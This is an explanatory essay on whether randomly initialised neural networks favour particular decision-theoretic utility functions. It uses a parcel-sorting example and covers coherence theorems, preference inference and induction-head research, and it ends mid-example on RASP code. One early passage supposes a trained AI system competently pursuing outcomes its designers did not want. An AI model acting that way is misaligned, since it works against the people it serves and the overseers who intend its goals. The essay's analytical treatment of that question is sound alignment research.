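# Utility functions and the neural network prior

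## The two meanings of utility function, and the question about neural networks

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent with one prefers the option whose outcomes have the highest average number, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In programming, a utility function is a small piece of code that does a routine job for other code. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights. The neural network prior is the probability that such a network computes a given function when its weights are drawn at random, before training. Whether this prior favours some decision-theoretic utility functions over others is a question for AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend.

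### A note and a reply

The question arose from an apparent misunderstanding. In *Hacking the Transformer Prior*, a short note on an online forum for alignment research, Alex Ray argued that any alignment failure that is very likely under the neural network prior probably deserves a lot of research attention. Ray added that it would also help to find ways to shift the prior towards networks that are better aligned or easier to interpret.

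The idea for a knob came from software. Ray writes better code with a good library of simple utility functions, and wondered whether a network could start with one too. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, seem to develop some utility functions of their own. Induction circuits, which continue a pattern from earlier in a text, are on this view "learned utility functions". The note proposed writing such functions into a small part of a network's starting weights and watching what training does with them.

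That use of the phrase is ordinary to a programmer. Dendron's *Code Utilities and how to find them*, a page of developer documentation, defines utility functions as modules that depend on few other packages and that many other packages can use. They are mostly in a folder named utils. A web programming course at Aalto University includes a typical example, a function that takes a page template and some data, adds the current user to the data and returns the finished page. Other parts of the program call this function instead of repeating its code, and it does not rank web pages by preference.

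One reader of the note replied that Ray surely meant functions of the /utils kind, but that on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment discussion takes place, "utility function" often refers to the concept from decision theory. The reader then asked which decision-theoretic utility functions are present in the neural network prior, and called this question "interesting (tho less useful)" without explaining why it was less useful.

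One possible reason is that an engineer can write an induction circuit by hand, put it into a network, train the network and see what happens to the circuit. It is much less clear what they would write into the weights to install a preference, or how they would recognise one after training. Still, the reply's question has some weight under the note's own test for what deserves attention. A system that competently pursues outcomes its designers did not want is a clear alignment failure, and if random weights already favour such systems, designers would want to know before training.

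"Task-performing function" is a clearer name for the programmer's kind. It covers any computation that turns an input into a useful output, from a few lines of code to a whole network. "Utility function" can then refer only to the decision theorist's kind.

### A network that sorts parcels

Suppose a parcel depot has a camera over the belt and three chutes labelled North, South, and Inspect, where a person looks at parcels the machine cannot place. A neural network receives the camera's picture of each label as a grid of numbers. It multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums (a common one replaces every negative number with zero). It repeats these steps through several layers to produce three scores, one for each chute, and the machine opens the chute with the highest score.

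*Magna Alta Doctrina*, an essay on deep learning, compares a network of this sort to an electronic circuit. A wire in a digital circuit is either present or absent, but a network's connections have weights that can change slightly, so a computer can search through possible circuits in small steps. This search is called training.

Suppose the label on the belt belongs in South and the untrained network produces 2.0 for North, 1.0 for South and 0.1 for Inspect. A standard formula, softmax, turns scores into probabilities: raise *e* to the power of each score, then divide by the total. That gives 66 per cent for North, 24 for South and 10 for Inspect, so the parcel goes the wrong way. The loss is a number for how wrong the network was. A common choice is

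loss = −ln(probability of the correct chute),

which here is −ln(0.242), or about 1.42. Had the network given South a probability of 1, the loss would have been zero.

Gradient descent is the method that brings the loss down. For each weight *w* it works out the slope of the loss, that is, how much the loss would change if the weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a little way downhill:

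new *w* = old *w* − step size × slope.

To illustrate one step, we can treat the three scores as the only weights. The slope for the correct chute is its probability minus 1, and the slope for each of the others is its probability. With a step size of 0.1, South's score rises from 1.0 to about 1.08, North's drops to 1.93 and Inspect's to 0.09. The loss falls from 1.42 to 1.32. The parcel would still go north after this step, but probably not after many thousands of labels with all the weights moving.

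Training may have produced a group of weights in the middle layers that responds strongly when the postcode starts with N and weakly otherwise. One later part of the network might use that signal to choose a chute, and another might use it to determine whether the label is legible. This group of weights is a task-performing function in the note's sense, like the lines that fill in the web page, except that it was learned. The whole network is also a task-performing function, which takes in a picture and outputs a chute. Nothing in this description requires either function to rank outcomes.

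### Why loss, reward and utility are different things

Often nobody has a list of correct answers to train on. The depot's designer can then let the network try chutes and have a counter at the far end award 1 point for each parcel that arrives on time and 0 otherwise. The points are a reward, and training makes the choices that led to points more probable. People who train networks this way call the network's rule for choosing an action in each situation a policy. In the depot, the policy is the same rule as before, from pictures to chutes.

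Loss and reward are both scores that a designer picks, so they are easy to confuse. The loss compares the network's probabilities with an answer, and a lower score is better. Its formula must have a slope for gradient descent to follow. A reward scores what happened to the parcel, with higher being better, and it can change abruptly from one outcome to another. Training on reward therefore needs an extra step to convert the reward into a loss-like quantity with a slope in the weights.

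The network needs neither score once training ends. A technician can unplug the counter and delete the loss formula, and the network will sort parcels exactly as it would have otherwise, because the picture and the weights determine its output. The scores shaped the weights, but that doesn't mean the weights contain a copy of the scores or anything that pursues them.

A utility function would belong to the sorter itself. Suppose the depot has two chutes to the south, one fast and rough, the other slow and gentle, and the sorter values a parcel on time at 1, a late one at 0.6 and a crushed one at 0. The fast chute crushes one parcel in ten and delivers the other nine on time, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The slow chute always delivers late, so its expected utility is 0.6, and the sorter picks the fast one. If wear makes the fast chute crush half its parcels, its expected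 utility drops to 0.5, and a sorter that knows about the wear switches to the slow chute. It would do so whenever the fast chute crushed more than 40 per cent of its parcels.

The designer's reward, by contrast, gave a late parcel and a crushed parcel the same 0. A sorter whose utility function copied the reward would keep using the fast chute even if it crushed 99 parcels in a hundred, because the slow chute never earns a point. So the reward and the sorter's utility function can assign different values to the same parcel. The loss doesn't depend on what the sorter would do with a worn-out chute unless someone has included the right answer for that case in the training labels.

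The parcel network's scores, as they stand, are not enough to credit it with a preference. A score of 2.0 for North reflects how pictures and chutes were paired in training, and it is attached to an action, whereas the utilities above are attached to what happens to the parcel. Suppose the drivers swap their vans, so that the North chute feeds the southbound van, and someone puts up a sign about the swap in view of the camera. A network that learned only to match labels with chutes will keep using the same chutes and send every parcel the wrong way. For the network to prefer arrival in the right town, its choice would at least have to depend on where the parcel will end up, given the information on the sign.

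The sign matters to the test. A human clerk who badly wanted the parcels to arrive but had not heard about the vans would make the same mistake.

A network could pass in more than one way. It might predict where the parcel will go for each chute, score each prediction and choose the chute with the highest score. Or it might have seen many swaps in training and learned a bigger mapping, from label and sign together to chute, that involves no prediction or valuation. The two networks could behave identically in the depot for years.

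### Three questions inside one

As the last pair of networks shows, we can't say which utility functions the prior contains until we decide what counts as having one. If a set of numbers only has to describe the sorter's choices correctly, both networks have a utility function. If the computation must contain and use those numbers, only the network that compares predictions has one. A researcher who applies the lenient standard will find utility functions throughout the prior, while one who applies the strict standard may find hardly any, even if they agree on all the facts about the networks.

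A prior is the probability someone gives to a possibility before seeing a particular piece of evidence. *Decision problems* (2019), a set of lecture slides from the University of Oslo, uses the example of an 80 per cent chance of rain that is updated after a weather forecast. Bayes' theorem updates the prior by multiplying each possibility's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that possibility, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

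For networks, the possibilities are functions. We can draw the parcel network's weights at random a thousand times and record which function each draw computes. In this invented example, 300 draws send everything North, 20 sort by the first letter of the postcode, 5 sort by the colour of the label's border, and the remaining 675 do something useless. In reality, useful functions would be far rarer. Every northern label in the training pictures also happens to have a blue border, so the letter rule and the border rule fit the training data equally well, and no other function fits it. Of the 25 draws that fit, 20 sort by letter, so the letter rule has a probability of 80 per cent. The prior alone favours the letter rule. If a southern office starts using blue labels, the depot will find out which rule the network learned.

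The possibilities in that exercise are rules that map pictures to chutes, not utility functions. Even going from weights to rules takes some care, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a middle layer, along with all their connections, does not change the output. Going from rules to preferences is harder. A sorter that uses the fast chute when that chute crushes one parcel in ten behaves as if a late parcel were worth 0.6, 0.3, or any other value below 0.9. The rule's probability therefore does not determine the probability of each of these utility functions without an added assumption about how to divide that probability among them.

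The word "present" in the reply is also imprecise. Random weights have some chance, perhaps an extremely small one, of producing almost any function that a network of that design can compute. In that sense nearly all of these functions are present, and the more useful question is how much probability each one gets. That depends on the design, which may be why Ray wrote of the prior for various architectures. *Magna Alta Doctrina* describes a designer's code as an informal prior, a rough plan for a circuit whose details the designer never needs to know. People also use "prior" to mean the probabilities a trained language model assigns to text before it is given a prompt. Training data have already shaped those probabilities, so this prior is different from the prior over functions at random weights.

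Training may not favour the same rules as the prior. The 80 per cent figure above rests on the assumption that training works like drawing networks at random and discarding those that fail. Gradient descent instead starts from a single random network and changes it step by step to reduce the loss, so it could arrive at the border rule much more often than one time in five. Training on reward might depart even further from the prior, because the network's own choices determine which parcels it learns from.

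Two other notes by Ray support opposite views on this. One compares building an advanced AI to placing a ball, imprecisely, on hilly ground with many basins, almost all of them bad. Where the ball starts determines where it comes to rest. But the hills represent an agent's improvement of itself, and gradient descent on a parcel sorter is a tamer process. The other note is about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly in ways that make a network go wrong, as a well-placed sticker on a label might. According to Ray, many exist at initialisation, but a trained network also has some that were absent at the start, so training must have introduced them. The argument appears under the heading of a "wild conjecture" about where adversarial training leads, and it concerns errors, which are very different from preferences. If it is right, even a complete description of the prior would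 not account for everything a trained network does.

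## When a system can be said to have a utility function

The parcel sorter valued a late parcel at 0.6, but we have not yet explained where that number comes from. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that such numbers can be derived from preferences alone, provided the preferences meet four consistency conditions. Their theorem is a common reason for modelling a rational agent as maximising expected utility, though it is easy to read more into it than they proved.

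### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The theorem is about preferences between gambles. A gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 90 per cent chance that a parcel arrives on time and a 10 per cent chance that the chute crushes it. A certain outcome counts as a gamble too. Write A ≽ B if the sorter likes gamble A at least as much as gamble B, and A ~ B if it is indifferent. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* lists the four axioms:

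- Completeness: for any two gambles, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The sorter can always compare them.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A ≽ B, then a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise is at least as good as the same gamble with B in place of A. The converse holds too.

The utilities then follow in a few steps. Give the best outcome (on time) the number 1 and the worst (crushed) the number 0. By continuity there is some mixture of those two that the sorter likes exactly as much as a late parcel. If the mixture has a 60 per cent chance of on time, a late parcel gets 0.6. Now take a gamble with equal chances of late and on time. Independence allows us to replace "late" with its mixture, which leaves an overall chance of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8 of on time and 0.2 of crushed.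 Every gamble boils down to a chance of the best outcome in this way, and the sorter prefers the gamble with the higher chance. In general, for a gamble that gives outcome *x*ᵢ with probability *p*ᵢ,

expected utility = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ),

and A ≽ B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's.

The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends was arbitrary, because preferences determine only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. Any function *v*(*x*) = *a* × *u*(*x*) + *b*, with *a* positive, describes the same preferences. If we multiply the sorter's utilities by 10 and add 5, they become 15, 11 and 5, and the sorter still abandons the fast chute when it crushes more than 40 per cent of its parcels. Squaring the original utilities does change the preferences, because a late parcel drops from 0.6 to 0.36 and the sorter would keep using the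 fast chute until it crushed 64 per cent.

The axioms are hard to satisfy. A parcel sorter might not rank one crushed parcel as better than, worse than or equal to ten late ones, which would violate completeness. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that rational agents need not satisfy the axioms, and that designers could build tools with locally coherent preferences that no single utility function represents.

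### Choosing as if

If the sorter satisfies all four axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof guarantees that some utility function describes its preferences. The proof doesn't show how the sorter makes its choices.

A related theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that the derived numbers need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, and that a different formula might match its psychology better. It adds that the expected-utility description may be the best explanation of the preferences, and so a reasonable guess at what the agent believes and wants. People's own reports of their beliefs and desires give that guess some independent support, but a network that sorts parcels makes no such reports.

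The lenient standard requires only an as-if utility function, which correctly describes the system's choices. The strict standard requires a represented utility function, which is an evaluation of outcomes that the system computes internally and uses to choose.

A system can have the first without the second. Suppose a technician watches the sorter for a month and writes a rule on a card: "Use the fast chute if it crushes fewer than 40 parcels in a hundred; otherwise use the slow one." A second machine follows the card. Its choices between the two chutes fit the utilities 1, 0.6 and 0 perfectly, but the machine never predicts what will happen to a parcel or assigns a value to a late one.

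With a single rule, the 40 on the card is arguably just 1 − 0.6 in another form. The difference shows when the card has twenty rules, for twenty combinations of chutes, and customers start to mind late parcels less. In the machine that computes expected utilities, a technician can change 0.6 to 0.95, and every choice involving a late parcel changes to match, including choices about chutes the depot hasn't installed yet. On the card, the technician has to rewrite the rules one by one and add a new rule for each new chute.

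Real systems can be harder to classify than these two machines. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a forum post about the different claims people make with the term, points out that coherence theorems only require an agent to act as if it forms probabilities and then picks the option with the highest expected value. The agent may not have separate parts for these two jobs. The commenter's example is the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something like a vehicle's position from noisy measurements.

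### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

A worse problem with as-if utility functions is that every system has one if we are free to choose what counts as an outcome. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah made this objection in his post "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior".

A sorter's history is the complete record of what it saw and did. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives a history the value 1 if the sorter followed that policy throughout and 0 otherwise. For example, the random network from earlier sends everything North. With three parcels and three chutes, there are 27 possible sequences of choices. North three times gets the value 1, and the other 26 get 0. The network always gets 1 and no other policy can beat it, so it trivially maximises expected utility. The same construction works for a network that opens chutes according to the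 colour of the label's border, or for a robot that only twitches.

(Shah's own version gives one point for each step at which the action matches the policy. That needs some care if actions affect how long the process runs, because an agent might depart from the policy once in order to collect more points later. Scoring the whole history avoids this.)

The four axioms allow this construction because they constrain how preferences relate to one another, not what the preferences are about. If each outcome is a complete history and there is no uncertainty, most of the axioms don't apply, and transitivity is easy to satisfy by ranking the history that happened above all the others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* therefore concludes that any history of behaviour is consistent with a coherent agent.

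Shah disputed the argument that a very capable AI system must look like an expected-utility maximiser, and must therefore pursue goals in the way that worries people. The second step fails if a twitching robot also maximises expected utility. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his reasoning as two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It accepts the argument as technically sound but holds that Shah missed an important connection between maximising utility and being goal-directed. Shah thought people might well build advanced AI systems that have goals, but that the case for this has to rest on facts about how people build AI. He also expected that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, since a function that fits inside a system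 must be fairly simple.

If utility functions over whole histories count, every network has one, whether its weights are random or trained, so this lenient standard doesn't distinguish trained networks from random ones.

The same problem also arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy then does equally well. Mario Martin notes in university lecture slides on the subject that any constant reward has the same defect.

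The zero reward fits every policy as well as it fits the observed one. The 0-or-1 scoring of histories fits the observed policy and no other, but only because someone copied that policy into it. Early methods of inverse reinforcement learning avoided the zero reward by looking for a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This test doesn't rule out the 0-or-1 scoring, which does very well on it.

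### One policy, several explanations

Both difficulties arise even if we assume the system is good at achieving its goals. Without that assumption they get much worse, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wrote about people, who are not reliably rational, but the mathematics applies to any policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner *p*. The planner turns the reward function into a policy π, so that *p*(R) = π, and includes any biases and mistakes in how the agent does this. An observer sees only π and wants to know R. Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π.

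For example, a sorter uses its fast chute when that chute is in good condition and its slow chute when the fast one is worn. The table gives the reward for each choice under three explanations of this policy.

| Situation and choice | Rational | Anti-rational | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good order, fast chute | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Good order, slow chute | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worn, fast chute | 0 | 0 | 0 |
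| Worn, slow chute | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| How the planner chooses | highest reward | lowest reward | ignores reward, follows π |

All three explanations produce the same two choices. On the rational explanation, the sorter always gets the result it prefers, on the anti-rational one it always gets the worst available result, and on the indifferent one it has no preferences. The utilities from the parcel example can be reversed in the same way. The sorter might value a crushed parcel at 1, a late one at 0.4 and a punctual one at 0, and be so bad at planning that it always picks the chute with the lowest expected utility. If the fast chute crushes one parcel in ten, its expected utility is 0.1 and the slow chute's is 0.4, so the sorter picks the fast chute, as before.

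Watching the sorter for longer won't resolve the ambiguity, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy and can predict every action. Unlike the ambiguity in von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, this one can do harm, since a helper who acts on the wrong explanation could start crushing parcels. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues on how large the helper's regret can be, where regret is the value lost by not following the best policy. Whatever policy the helper adopts, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the greatest regret that any policy could incur under any reward function.

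The natural objection is that the anti-rational story is contrived and we should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann test this objection using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour contain the policy, because running the planner on the reward gives π. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each explanation in the table adds very little code to a program for π. The rational one adds a rule that gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to anything else, plus a loop that finds the highest number. The anti-rational one adds two minus signs to that. The indifferent one needs only π and a zero. All three are therefore about as short as any explanation of the behaviour can be. The mirror image of the correct explanation is only two minus signs longer, so we can't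 even use simplicity to tell whether the agent likes or hates what it brings about.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the correct explanation of human behaviour is not as short as these, though they offer this as a conjecture. A correct explanation would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of a social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes what people paid, but not how much of the payment was a mistake. Judgements about that vary between cultures, and even within one person from day to day, so they add information that is not in the policy. If each bit halves an explanation's prior probability, 20 bits of added information would make the correct explanation start out about a million times less probable than the one in which people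 never make mistakes.

Program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by requiring a "reasonable" language, meaning one where operations like the minus signs and the loop are short. How to define a reasonable language is an open problem, but a language in which the correct explanation is short only because its inventor built it in doesn't help an observer who doesn't already know that explanation.

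They conclude that the observer needs an assumption about what counts as approximately rational or about which rewards are likely. They call such assumptions normative because observation alone cannot establish them. People who agree about each other's motives must already share some of these assumptions.

Unlike with a person, we can read all of a neural network's weights. If they show that the sorter computes a number for each predicted result and opens the chute with the highest, that is evidence about its mechanism that we couldn't get by watching it, and it counts against the explanation that the sorter is indifferent. It doesn't fully rule out the explanation that the sorter has the opposite utility function and chooses badly. A sorter might compute a number for expected damage and choose the lowest. We would normally say that it is good at minimising damage, rather than that it assigns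 high utility to damage and chooses badly, but the weights are the same under either description. To say that a system represents a utility function, we therefore need the convention that utility is whatever the system's choices tend to raise.

### Which utility functions to exclude

Several people have responded to the triviality objection by restricting which utility functions count. The obvious restriction is to functions that depend only on results, such as where the parcel ends up, and not on how it got there.

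*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, considers a world without chance in which an agent sees the current state and picks an action at each step, and only the final state has any value. For example, a van can drive to any of three towns each day for a week, and only its location on Sunday evening counts. Its policy is to stay wherever it is. If this policy is optimal, a van that starts in the north can't do better by finishing in the south, so the north must be at least as good as the south. The same argument applies to a van that starts in any other town, so all three towns must be equally good. The policy is therefore optimal only if all final states have the same value, in which case every policy is optimal, as with Ng and Russell's zero reward.

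The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of being in state *s* at time *t* is the highest value the agent can still reach from there:

V(*s*, *t*) = the maximum of V(*s*′, *t* + 1) over all states *s*′ reachable in one step.

An optimal policy always moves to an available state with the highest value. If a policy picks *A* over *B* from one starting point and *B* over *A* from another at the same time step, *A* and *B* must have equal values, and so must the final states they lead to. If enough of these reversals link all the final states, every final state must have the same value, so only a trivial utility function makes the policy optimal. If some final states remain unlinked, ranking the linked groups by which ones the policy chooses over others gives a nontrivial utility function that makes the policy optimal.

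So the restriction is substantive. It also makes the example of the swapped vans at the parcel depot more exact. A network that always opens the North chute sends parcels north rather than south on a normal day, and south rather than north when the drivers have swapped vans. If only the destination counts, any utility function that makes this policy optimal must value the two towns equally. The network therefore does not prefer northern delivery, however often it opens that chute. The clerk who hadn't heard about the swap would also be judged to have no such preference, but unfairly, because the theorem assumes that the agent always knows the current state. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that uncertainty about the state "completely destroys the proof".

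The cost of fuel could also justify leaving the van where it is, since a small penalty for each journey makes that policy optimal again. The theorem excludes such penalties by assuming that every step before the last has a reward of zero. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if we can choose rewards for the earlier steps freely, any policy is optimal for some nontrivial choice. In Wentworth's earlier post, *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, constraints likewise appear only when utility is long-term. Wentworth and Lorell reply that coherence was always about utility over some specific stuff, typically far away in time from the decision. They add that coherence comes in degrees, because a nearly optimal policy can reverse itself only between states of nearly equal value. Numerical measures of coherence can build on this idea.

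That is a good answer to the charge that coherence has no content, but it is less clear whether it helps predict what a trained network will be like. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objects that people move from the uncontroversial claim that a system can be represented as a utility maximiser to the much stronger claim that it resembles a maximiser internally or relative to some limited set of resources. The stronger claim needs its own argument. Valuing only final states is also not obviously right even for people. A participant in the discussion of *What are we assuming about utility functions?* argued that human values concern whole histories, since we would prevent suffering in the past if we could. The restriction to final states also fails if the final state contains a record of what happened. If the depot has a logbook, for example, a utility function over final states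 can reward any sequence of actions by rewarding what the log contains.

Older arguments for coherence use trades over resources. Suppose a depot manager prefers a red van to a blue one, a blue one to a green one and a green one to a red one, and will pay a pound for each improvement. After three swaps, the manager has the original van and three pounds less. This looks like a mistake unless the manager enjoys swapping vans. The argument therefore works only if money and vans matter for their later use and the trading itself has no value, which again restricts what the utility function can be about. The argument also supports transitivity better than independence. A similar scheme can drain money from an agent that violates independence, but only if the stated probabilities are correct. An agent with other beliefs about the odds may reasonably think each trade is a good one.

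Defenders of these arguments can reply that reinforcement learning that scores an agent on later results penalizes going round in circles and wasting resources, so it tends to remove preferences for doing so. This seems right for such training, but the assumption that results matter then comes from the training setup, which is the kind of extra fact that Shah said the argument needed. That fact doesn't apply to an untrained network with random weights.

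The remaining proposal is to require that the utility function be simple. A table of a chess program's moves would be enormous, but the goal of winning and a search through possible continuations describe the same moves briefly. The 0-or-1 scoring of histories saves no space, because it contains the whole policy. We can therefore use simplicity to judge when a description in terms of goals is worth having. But it is a poor condition for having a utility function at all, since human values are complicated and we would not want to say that people lack preferences for that reason. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also still applies. If the shortest program for the chess moves is a search for wins, a program that produces the same moves by aiming to lose and always choosing the worst move for that aim is only a few characters longer.

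### Preferences without a function over worlds

All of this assumes that an agent with coherent preferences has a utility function over complete outcomes, whether those are final states or histories. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, has argued that such an agent need not have one. He argues against the view that a utility function takes in a complete possible universe, described in terms of our best physics, and returns a number.

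Demski has two objections to this view. First, an agent whose preferences are about particles would have to rebuild them whenever its understanding of physics changed, whereas people care about things like human welfare without knowing what the world is ultimately made of. Second, the view requires the agent to be able to compute the utility of a universe, which rules out some preferences that seem intelligible. For example, an agent might want someone to press a certain button at some point, so that the utility is 1 if that ever happens and 0 if it never does. No finite stretch of history without a press establishes that the utility is 0, so no program can calculate this function from a description of the universe as it unfolds.

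His alternative is a framework due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, which attaches values to events. An event is anything that may or may not be true, such as "the parcel is late". The main rule is that the value of "A or B", for events that can't both happen, is the average of their values weighted by probability:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)].

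If a late parcel has probability 0.3 and value 0.6, and a crushed one has probability 0.1 and value 0, then "not on time" has value 0.18 ÷ 0.4 = 0.45. An agent can keep its values consistent in this way without assigning a number to any complete universe. It may also be able to calculate the expected value of an event, such as "nobody presses the button this week", even when it can't compute the utility of each universe in which the event occurs.

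Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the mathematical theory of agents, agrees that the problem about physics is real but doubts this framework solves it. A solution would have to specify the language in which the agent states its events and how the values of those events change as the agent learns, and Demski's case provides neither. She also thinks the problem can be solved without giving up utility functions, because an agent can have a utility function over parcels or people and treat physics as a more detailed account of how those things behave. She has developed a theory along these lines, which she says has caveats.

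She is more sceptical about the button. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, runs it, and presses the button if and when the program halts. We can compute the probability of any finite record of the button, but not the probability that anyone ever presses it, because that would require knowing which programs eventually halt. So moving from universes to events does not always make the values computable. Preferences like this can also leave an agent with no best policy. Demski responds that he wants to allow as many rational preferences as possible, to avoid excluding some that people have, and that he would settle for a limit on how badly an agent does instead of a guarantee that it does best.

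I think Kosoy has the stronger argument on computability only for examples as strange as hers, which nobody needs in order to run a depot. The two accounts are closer than they look on physics, which is the point that matters for networks. Both allow values to attach to things like a late or crushed parcel. Anyone looking for a represented utility function in a network can therefore start with distinctions the network already makes, without having to find a number for every possible state of the depot.

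## Functions that perform tasks: learned subroutines and learned mappings

Most of the functions that researchers have found inside trained networks perform small tasks and do not rank outcomes. The best studied is the induction head, the main part of the circuit that Ray's note called a learned utility function. Whole networks are harder to classify because some may compare outcomes while computing an answer.

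### How an induction head works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. In a transformer, attention heads perform much of this computation. At each position in the text, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position.

Suppose the depot's log reads "Ada Byrne signed. Ada" and the model has to predict the next token. If we count each word and the full stop as one token, "Ada" is at positions 1 and 5. The name never appeared in the training data, so the model can't have memorised it.

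A head in an early layer puts nearly all its weight on the token just before the current one. At position 2 it adds a note that "Byrne" came after "Ada", at position 3 a note that "signed" came after "Byrne", and so on. A second head, the induction head, uses these notes, so it has to be in a later layer. At position 5, where the current token is "Ada", it gives a high weight to any position with the note "came after Ada", which here is position 2. It copies "Byrne" from there and raises the score of "Byrne" as the next token.

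The circuit would do the same for any pair of tokens, so it is not a table of common word pairs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by a test on repeated sequences of random tokens. When a token recurs, the head must attend to the token that followed it last time, and the head's output must raise that following token's score.

The circuit is a function that performs a task and has no preference about the result. It doesn't compare the consequences of writing "Byrne" with those of writing another name. If a different Ada had signed for the second parcel, the circuit would still make "Byrne" more likely, and the log would be wrong.

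### How much depends on induction heads

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and removed individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. They wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use what is in its prompt without any change to its weights. They measured this ability as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew suddenly early in training, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the gap grew at that time instead. Removing the heads from small models closed much of the gap. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models too, but described the evidence there as mainly correlational.

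Later experiments have weakened that proposal. People often use "in-context learning" to mean something more specific than a falling loss, namely that the model sees a few worked examples of a task in its prompt and then does another one. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact code for the task that the examples demonstrate. Some heads do both to some degree, so they removed induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this did about as little harm as removing heads at random. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads did substantial harm. On the older measure, the loss gap, induction heads mattered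 more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Much of the disagreement with the 2022 work therefore came from using different measures.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, and that the reverse never happens. They speculated that the simple copying circuit helps the network to learn the more abstract one. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a version of this idea by training a model with a billion weights while ignoring its loss on every token that it could have predicted by copying from an earlier matching pair (31.7 per cent of the tokens). The model was 66 per cent less accurate than an ordinary one at continuing a repeated random sequence.

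The altered model could still do tasks whose answers it can't copy, such as giving "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing "Athens" for Greece. Across 34 such tasks it averaged 19.5 per cent and the ordinary model 20.6. When the researchers removed examples that happened to share the right answer, the altered model scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1. A strong copying circuit therefore doesn't seem to be a necessary stage in learning such tasks, though the main results come from one training run of each model, and the altered model still had some weak induction heads.

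In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) did the opposite, mixing snippets of repeated random tokens into the training text. Induction heads became more active, but the models did not reliably get better at learning from examples. Removing the most active induction heads harmed performance more than removing random ones, and the relative harm was greatest in models trained only on natural text. A network can therefore contain an easily detected circuit without depending on it much.

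How much models depend on induction heads also varies with the task and the model's design. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance on an artificial sequence task without their induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found that models that repeat a block of layers rely on induction heads more than ordinary models do, including for learning from examples.

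Induction heads also do more than copy exact repeats. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy tokens verbatim from heads that copy word meanings; the second kind is useful in translation. Luger, Kamath and colleagues found a head that matches rhymes in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial language model (*HeadVis*, 2026). At the word "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" and makes another line break more likely. The head matches words loosely, by vowel sound, but it copies the line break literally, as in the example with Ada.

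### Writing the function as a program

We can write the induction circuit as three lines of code in the style of RASP, a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed around the operations a transformer has available. "Select" decides which positions each position will look at. "Aggregate" combines the information from those positions. Other operations act on each position separately. In simplified notation, the program is:

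1. previous = aggregate(select(position is one before mine), token)
2. match = select(its "previous" equals my token)
3. next = aggregate(match, token)

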